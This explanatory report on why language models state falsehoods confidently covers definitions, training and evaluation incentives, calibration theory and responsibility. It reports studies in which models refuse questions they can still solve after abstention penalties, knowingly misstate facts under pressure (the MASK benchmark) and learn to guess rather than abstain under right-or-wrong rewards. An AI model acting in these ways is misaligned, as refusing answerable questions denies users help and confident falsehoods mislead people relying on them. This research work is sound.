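# Responsibility for Confident Errors in Language Model Products: Training, Evaluation, Design and Liability

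## What confident errors are and who takes part in making a chatbot

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies also build them into search engines, customer-service tools and software for lawyers and doctors. The models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations.

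*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Nature*, begins with a question put to three chatbots on 11 November 2025: "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange and whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. A diagram in the article shows two acceptable replies, "I don't know" and a correct expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain. The article does not make clear whether any of the chatbots searched the web, so the case shows what three products did on one day, not the most that the models could do. Kalai used the same question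 in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from that lecture, records two more answers, both from Claude Sonnet 4: the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which has other initials, and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

### Confident errors and other kinds of error

A confident error is a false statement that carries no sign of doubt. Only the wording matters, so a false answer still counts if the model gave it a probability of one in five but the text contains no hedge. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They argue that fluency no longer separates good answers from bad ones, since nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, and that an unhedged false statement gives the reader no cue to check it.

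"Hallucination" is a looser term than "confident error". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives two definitions a few lines apart, one that requires confidence and one that covers any plausible falsehood, while the notes of Kalai's lecture apply the word to any false information a model outputs. Kim and colleagues audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers that were clearly marked as uncertain.

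The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the objection that a language model produces text without regard to truth, rather than misperceiving anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology prefers "confabulation", which covers false content that a system presents confidently, according to *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

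A confident error differs from an error stated with doubt. A chatbot that replies "PGGB may be a bank, but I am not sure" is wrong, but it gives the reader a reason to check. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a grader should not treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. Much testing does treat them as the same. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the dominant method for checking only whether a response is accurate, which gives a model that was wrong with high confidence the same score as one that was wrong but expressed appropriate uncertainty.

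A lying model tells the user something that contradicts information it has. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add that the speaker must intend the receiver to accept the statement as true. If the model's belief is itself false, they call the model inaccurate rather than lying. To find the belief, they ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and look for consistent answers. They then ask about the same fact in a setting that gives a reason to misstate it, such as a press statement, and compare the answers. Among ten models from early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, so the rates are no guide to current products. A more lasting result is that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training while honesty, if anything, fell.

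The boundary between lies and other confident errors is less clear than this suggests. Ren and colleagues build intent into the scenario rather than measuring it. *HACK* (2025) calls any answer "dishonest" if it does not align with the model's internal knowledge, regardless of intent. Kim and colleagues found many wrong answers that became right when they reworded the question without adding information. They call these errors semantic illusions, and reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects. In a semantic illusion the model had the information, but nothing suggests an aim to mislead, so it seems wrong to call the error a lie. Sometimes nobody can tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty is then operationally undefined. The PGGB answers are confident errors whether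 or not they count as dishonest, since the definition requires only a false sentence without a hedge.

Some errors are facts that were true when they were written down but have since gone out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games. The answer is wrong but agrees with what the model learned, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) does. An outdated answer misleads a user who relies on it as badly as an invented one, but the distinction is useful for finding the remedy. Newer documents or a web search will correct an outdated fact, and the party that maintains the documents is often not the one that trained the model.

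A model can also report a false source faithfully. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Mars" is the faithful answer, while "Paris" is true but misreports the document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treated faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination and kept factuality separate, but more recent surveys, such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), count failures of either kind as hallucination. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, the standard of truth and a rule for conflicts between standards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a human example, in which a referee honestly passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call. A chatbot that drops "according to the document" and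 simply places the Olympics on Mars, however, has made a confident error of its own, even though the claim came from the document.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The model may state its confidence in words or only compute it internally. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where rain should fall on 80% of the days forecast to have an 80% chance of rain. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", or asking for more information.

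Suppose a calibrated model is asked 100 questions. Its confidence is 80% on 50 of them and 30% on the other 50, so it should get about 40 right in the easier half and 15 in the harder half.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Answer only at 80% confidence | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The model is equally well calibrated under both policies. If it states every answer as fact, answering every question gives the user 45 confident errors. Abstaining on the harder half reduces that to 10 but also loses 15 correct answers. Good calibration shows where errors are likely, but it protects users only when the model or the product turns low confidence into a warning or an abstention.

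Models differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Of the questions each model attempted, the newer one answered about 46% correctly and the older one about 24%.

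### The parties behind an answer

Several parties are involved in producing and using a chatbot's answers. Data suppliers provide the text and examples from which a model learns. The developer trains and releases the model, and benchmark makers write the tests used to evaluate it. The deployer puts the model into a product or service and configures it. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A professional user, such as a lawyer, may pass on an answer from the product, and the end user is the person who finally relies on it.

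Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a close look at the early steps because its developer published the training data, code and intermediate versions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main run on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including crawled material and academic PDFs, followed by two shorter runs on selected material and long documents. For the larger model, this took about 47 of 56 days. The people who wrote the text are data suppliers, mostly without knowing it. The developer chooses which text to include and how often the model trains on it. For statistical reasons, even a model trained on accurate text is prone to invent rare facts.

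Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Olmo 3 first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference tuning, in which it is trained on a better and a worse answer to the same request and shifts towards the better one. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes those that pass a check more likely. Computers can also generate the examples. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy used by the Olmo 3 models, reports about 4.9 million hours of processor time on a supercomputer to generate synthetic training data. Anyone who writes, generates or ranks the examples takes part in making the chatbot as a data supplier. The developer decides whether the good answers ever include "I don't know".

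Developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Outside organisations write many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, which comes from the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a group of contributors. The scoring rule determines what a developer can learn from the result. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 30.9 out of 100 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The score alone does not show how many of the remaining points were lost to confident errors and how many to abstentions, which makes a large difference to a user.

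Developers select among alternatives throughout development. Ettinger and colleagues tested choices on small models, using a benchmark suite they built for the purpose. They also ran the post-training stages several times with different settings and used evaluations to help decide which saved versions to keep. Kalai and colleagues observe that, in practice, scores also guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms. Benchmark makers therefore influence models they don't work on. Deployers may look at the same scores when they choose among released models.

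The deployer builds the product. It writes standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and may connect the model to web search or to the company's own documents. It also designs the page where the answer appears, decides whether to show sources beside it, and sets the conditions under which a human takes over. A software vendor may do much of this for the deployer, in which case the business named on the page may never have dealt with the developer. The professional user and the end user come last, and can still check an answer before acting on it.

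### Three senses of responsibility, and an example

A party is causally responsible for an error if a different choice by that party would have prevented the error or made it less likely. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame for that choice, given what it knew or could have found out and what it could reasonably have done. It is legally responsible if a statute, a contract or a court makes it liable for the harm. A party can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. For example, someone who wrote an old web page may have contributed to a false answer without deserving blame, and a company may owe compensation for an error it had no good way to foresee.

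In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant on a model licensed from an outside developer. The shop has connected the assistant to its documents, which explain how to return goods but give no deadline for refunds. A customer asks how long she has to claim a refund. The assistant answers "60 days" without hedging or citing a source. The shop's real deadline, which its staff know, is shorter.

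The answer is a confident error. No document gave the figure, so the assistant was not repeating a source's mistake, and 60 days was never the shop's policy, so the figure is not out of date either. Nothing suggests that the model had the right number and withheld it. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the claim would be "unknown" if judged only against the documents, and false if judged against the shop's actual policy, which is what the customer wanted to know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* includes a category of test questions for this kind of failure, in which a model supplies a value that is absent from the document it was given. The assistant could have abstained by replying that the documents give no deadline and offering to pass the question to the shop's staff.

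## Why models trained on accurate text still state falsehoods

A language model pretrained only on true sentences would probably still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this claim. The claim has exceptions, because a model would state nothing false if it answered every question with "I don't know", only repeated sentences from accurate text, or perfectly copied the distribution behind the training text. Pretraining is meant to produce that perfect copy, but learning it would take an impractical amount of data. The proof concerns the errors that result when a model trained on finite data only approximates the distribution.

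### From checking answers to writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with the simpler task of checking it, which they call "Is-It-Valid". In this task, a classifier labels each piece of text as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier because it gives every text a probability. It labels a text as valid if that probability is above a cutoff of 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

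Theorem 1 links the two tasks. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. For any model, and any training distribution without errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it labels wrongly. A coin toss would mislabel half of the items, so the factor of two implies that a model that classifies no better than a coin toss would generate errors nearly all the time.

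The term |V|/|E|, the number of valid replies divided by the number of wrong ones, is small when a question has many wrong replies. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total share of the model's output made up of texts the model accepts with those texts' share of the training distribution. This differs from the calibration of answers, which concerns how often they are right. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the accepted texts together had too much probability, scaling them all down would improve the model's predictions, and training that had settled at an optimum would already have made that change.

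The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Among rejected texts, the misclassified ones are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones receive at most |V|/|E| in total, since each receives at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

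Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. If the training distribution always gives the date, half the items to be labelled are valid. The model mislabels all of these and none of the others, so its labelling error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the theorem then puts the error rate for generated answers at 99.5% or more, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. If the model always replied "I don't know", it would make no errors, but δ would be 1 because the training distribution never contains that reply, and the theorem would set no minimum error rate.

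The same minimum would apply to a model that did not write one word at a time, if it fitted the text equally well, because any probability distribution over whole texts can also be expressed as a series of next-word predictions.

### Facts that appear only once

Misclassification is rare where a pattern separates valid texts from errors, as in spelling. Birthdays have no such pattern. Theorem 3 covers arbitrary facts of this kind, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and abstention also counts as valid. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

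error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are each the only mention of that person's birthday, as when a date appears in a single obituary. A pretrained model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though the minimum is lower with less training data. If δ is zero, it is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. Country capitals appear many times, so s is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

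The proof is about facts the model has never seen, not about forgetting facts it has seen only once. It uses the number of facts that appear once to estimate how many never appear. The method comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20%. This is because, if the naturalist sets aside each butterfly in turn, its species will be missing from the other 99 in exactly 20 of the 100 cases. Statisticians call the probability of something new the missing mass.

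In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues extend the estimate to data that contain abstentions and then apply the checking argument. For a question missing from the data, the model's output cannot depend on the correct answer, so its labels are right half the time on average. Doubling that misclassification rate gives the missing mass. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest, abstaining as often as the training distribution does. Abstentions in the training text therefore reduce guessing only in proportion to how often they occur. If the training data never include the answer to a certain question and people decline to answer it 30% of the time, this model declines 30% of the time and guesses in the other 70%.

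The bound is weak when few wrong answers are plausible. For example, a small online shop's refund deadline may well be missing from the training text, but if only five wrong deadlines are plausible, the term 2/|E| alone lowers the bound on the error rate by 40 percentage points.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from the earlier form of this result that simple counts in the training data can be used to estimate the hallucination rate if the model is well calibrated. A developer could in principle foresee which kinds of fact its pretrained model will invent. This is much harder for real text than for a list of birthdays, because the same fact may be worded in many ways.

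### Models that represent a task badly

Some errors are about information contained in the question itself. In the article's 2025 preprint, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech report asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, DeepSeek-V3's error was not due to a missing fact.

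A poor model design can force errors. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". It therefore has to give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind". If these are the only two endings and both sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on.

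Invented references to books and articles probably belong here as well. Authors, journals and universities mention a publication in many places, so few publications should appear only once in the training text, and the bound for arbitrary facts gives little reason to expect errors. Yet false references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had suggested that the cause might be a model's limited capacity, since it must hold many other kinds of information too. Both papers offer this as a possible but untested explanation. If it is right, letting the model consult a database would help even if the database held nothing beyond the training text, and a developer could not excuse an invented article by saying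 that the facts were rare.

Models also state falsehoods for other reasons. Real training text contains false statements that a model may repeat, and users ask questions unlike anything in that text. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, would take an impractical amount of computing to solve.

### An experimental test

Researchers can test the single-appearance bound by changing how often facts recur. Miao and Kearns (2025) did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied how often each entry recurred, trained every model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the share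 of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

An error rate of half the share of facts that appear only once in the training data is consistent with the theory, because the lower bound on errors is that share minus miscalibration, which also rose in these models. Miao and Kearns did not strictly test this inequality. They found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so their experiment supports the claim that errors rise as more facts appear only once, but it does not give a rate that applies to other models.

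They then fine-tuned four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. The share of each training set that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when this share was lower.

Miao and Kearns also reduced errors by deliberately making a model less calibrated. On a training set in which 27.65% of the examples appeared only once, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate of T5-Small fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. Miao and Kearns explain that the repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts it has learned, so it generates those more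 often and uncertain claims less often.

The effect of this remedy depended on the type of model. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to most current chatbots than T5 is. Early repetition reduced it, but only by 8–10%. Repetition can also make a model bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong, and Miao and Kearns leave open whether it harms reasoning by general rules. Still, the result gives reason to question the common practice of removing duplicates from training data, which may leave more facts appearing only once.

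These were small, old models, and they were trained on the biographies during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The study mainly measured the share of false statements in free generation, whereas chatbot users usually ask for a particular fact. The peer review was also not fully independent of the theory. *PNAS* lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

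### Are such errors inevitable?

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", a 2024 conference paper by Kalai and Vempala, contains the original single-appearance bound, for a simpler setting than the *Nature* article. The model produces documents instead of answering questions or abstaining, and each document contains at most one claim, such as that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains only facts and that far more false claims than true ones are possible. Their simplest bound also assumes that, given the training text, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. Habits weaken this last assumption, since a model can learn that someone eats the same lunch every day. Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce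 it, though it makes the model less calibrated. They also concede that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower for real text, for instance because documents contain several facts.

Giving up calibration may not be enough, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) study the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation, in the same setting. Since the training data contain only facts, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, and that more training data alone cannot remove its errors. On this account, making any new claims exposes a model to error. But Das and Srivastava also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever a rule separates true from false. Kalai and Vempala give the example of the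 inequality 17 < 124398. Perhaps nobody had ever written it down, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can produce it safely. The result therefore applies to facts that follow no such rule, such as birthdays, but not to arithmetic.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a stronger conclusion from the theory of computation. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the right answers. No model can learn all such functions, so any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but argues that enough good training data can make the probability of such errors negligible.

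A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. The OpenAI preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system does not contradict Theorem 1, because its output is so unlike ordinary text that it is poorly calibrated (its δ is large). The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had pretraining but no further training. Even this conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem gives a positive minimum error rate only when the model is well calibrated and the facts are hard to classify.

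Results from the 1930s on undecidable problems imply that a program that must answer every yes-or-no question in a sufficiently rich formal domain will get some wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid every error by never answering, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions it can be guaranteed to answer correctly. For a rich enough mathematical theory, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, so a program that never errs must abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. This limit disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only. Imamura stresses that the result concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

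Together, these results show that a model must sometimes be wrong if it is forced to answer every question, but can avoid errors if it may leave some unanswered. The developer and the deployer still have to choose how many answers a chatbot should give up to avoid a given number of errors.

The theorems of Kalai and colleagues leave out much of what determines a finished product's error rate. They assume that the training text has no errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorems do not define which texts count as errors, so they do not show how many false statements would be hedged. Most importantly, they describe a model just after pretraining. Later training can weaken the model's calibration and teach it to abstain, and a product can look facts up. A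 developer can fairly cite the theorems to explain why a pretrained model invents birthdays despite accurate training text, but not to excuse a chatbot that states an invented birthday as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers persist largely because tests reward guessing.

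## How later training changes the confidence a model expresses

Besides turning a pretrained model into an assistant, post-training changes how sure its answers sound and how often it declines to give one.

A model's confidence can mean the probability it computes for an answer, the number it gives when a user asks how sure it is, or how certain the answer's wording sounds. These three can differ, and most users see only the wording.

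### How preference training can reward assurance

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters first compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer a single score predicting how much raters would like it as a response to the request. The chatbot's model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

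Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for training the reward model. If R(x, y) is the score for answer y to request x, training reduces the average of

−log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

over all the comparisons. The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that a rater would pick the chosen answer: 50% for a gap of zero and 88% for a gap of two. Truth does not appear in the formula. It affects the scores only as far as raters notice errors, and a rater who cannot check a birthday has to judge the answer by other qualities, such as its wording.

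*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to assert instead. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports part of this argument. In its measurements, plain statements received an average reward-model score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human raters did not favour added certainty either, but they did mark down doubt. That bias is enough to encourage confident errors, because a wrong answer can sound confident simply by lacking a hedge. Models also used more expressions of certainty than of doubt after preference training, while pretrained and instruction-tuned models did the opposite.

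The hedged answers that raters rejected may also have been worse in other ways. Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. They tested a reward model and a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. Both consistently ranked the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. But training data for reward models rarely contain such scores, so the result may not carry over to hedges in ordinary prose.

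Leng and colleagues also tested two models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, before and after preference training, and asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before the training and clustered near the top of the scale after it.

Training for higher ratings sometimes improved calibration. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B themselves, its calibration error on CommonsenseQA (roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.21 to 0.17. This was probably because accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, slightly closer to the model's already excessive confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error rose from 0.86 to 0.88. The error for this model fell on most of their tests, although Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training worsened calibration.

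Developers have some control over the bias because they instruct the raters and choose the reward model. Researchers have also proposed rewards that favour accurate confidence. Public rankings based on user votes could add to the pressure, since voters also choose between answers they may be unable to check.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers plot calibration by grouping a model's answers by the probability the model gave them, then comparing each group's average probability with the share of its answers that were right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the usual early reference for such plots before and after post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* as evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated, and Leng and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are overconfident after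 preference training.

OpenAI also reported that post-training improved GPT-4's factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it was much better after preference training. Post-training can therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to recognise.

Calibration also varies between generations of models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. This comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

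In multiple-choice tests, the answer is a single token, so the token's probability gives the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple extended the measurement to free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on maths problems and factual questions, with models from four families. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident.

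Nakkiran and colleagues trace the difference to what each kind of training optimises. Suppose a model's information supports one answer with a probability of 60% and another with 40%. In pretraining, the model predicts text best by giving the two answers exactly those probabilities. If later training instead pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives the first answer with probability q has an expected reward of

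0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, meaning the model always gives the first answer. Its accuracy then rises from 52% to 60%, which a developer would welcome. But all 50 sampled answers would now agree, so the model would appear completely certain while being wrong 40% of the time.

Consistent with this account, the pretrained version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated than a related version that had also gone through DPO. Writing out reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident rather than overconfident. When pretrained models reasoned through GSM8K problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of their 50 answers to each problem than its accuracy warranted.

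Fine-tuning can improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared image question-answering models before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration improved more often than it declined. The training method therefore seems to matter more than whether a developer fine-tunes the model.

This kind of calibration is visible only across many answers. Someone who asks a pretrained model a question once sees one unqualified answer, with no sign that the model would have answered differently on other attempts.

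### Right-or-wrong rewards and abstention

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code. Under a simple reward scheme, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as problems with a key number removed.

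Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in a set of maths word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, and in 11 of the 12 cases the final rate was 9% or less. Refusals were already rare before the training, which removed most of them. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that explained why a problem had no solution would have counted as answering.

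A further experiment supports the view that the reward was responsible. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but all five tests with answerable questions were in maths, so the model may have been declining factual questions whether or not they had answers. Penalties for wrong answers carry a similar risk. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that they can push a model to refuse questions it can still solve.

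### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can create errors about facts that a model previously got right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question using several prompts. They called a fact known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did, and excluded the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

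Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on known facts, accuracy showed no such decline and ended at 96%. This model had 1.5 billion parameters, and two larger ones, with 7 and 8 billion, showed the same trends. The experiment reproduces a finding Gekhman and others published in 2024.

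Training a model on new facts can cause it to make errors about facts it already knew. The main cause seems to be interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. Another possible explanation is that training on questions the model cannot answer teaches it to guess. Kaplan and colleagues separated the two by teaching models invented facts, some about entities with realistic names and others about random strings of characters. If the training mainly taught guessing, both kinds should cause similar forgetting. Instead, forgetting grew sharply with the number of realistic names and stayed near zero for random strings, even with a million new facts. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan.

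The effect was smaller when the training data was more ordinary. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Accuracy on separate factual questions fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below where it began. When they used a method that penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, accuracy fell only 1.7 points from its peak.

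The study counts any new wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever its wording, so it shows a loss of accuracy, not a change in expressed confidence. The result matters for responsibility because the party that fine-tunes a model, which may be a deployer using its own documents, can check beforehand which facts are new to the model.

### Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A confident error can arise because nothing inside the model distinguishes the wrong answer from a right one, or because the model computes a signal that the answer may be wrong but doesn't express it. The calibration of pretrained models is evidence that this signal often exists, since their sampled answers vary more on questions they are likely to get wrong.

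A model's ratings of its own answers also help distinguish true answers from false ones. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts. Without special instructions, the model answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were false. When Zong and colleagues ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%, the share of false answers fell to 32%.

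They also tried telling the model what was at stake. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", asked for a confidence rating, and listed some principles of honest communication. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 70%. Whenever the model abstained, Zong and colleagues then made it guess, which showed what the abstention had withheld. Their rates imply the following results for every 100 questions:

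| Prompt | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45 | 52 | under 1 | about 3 |
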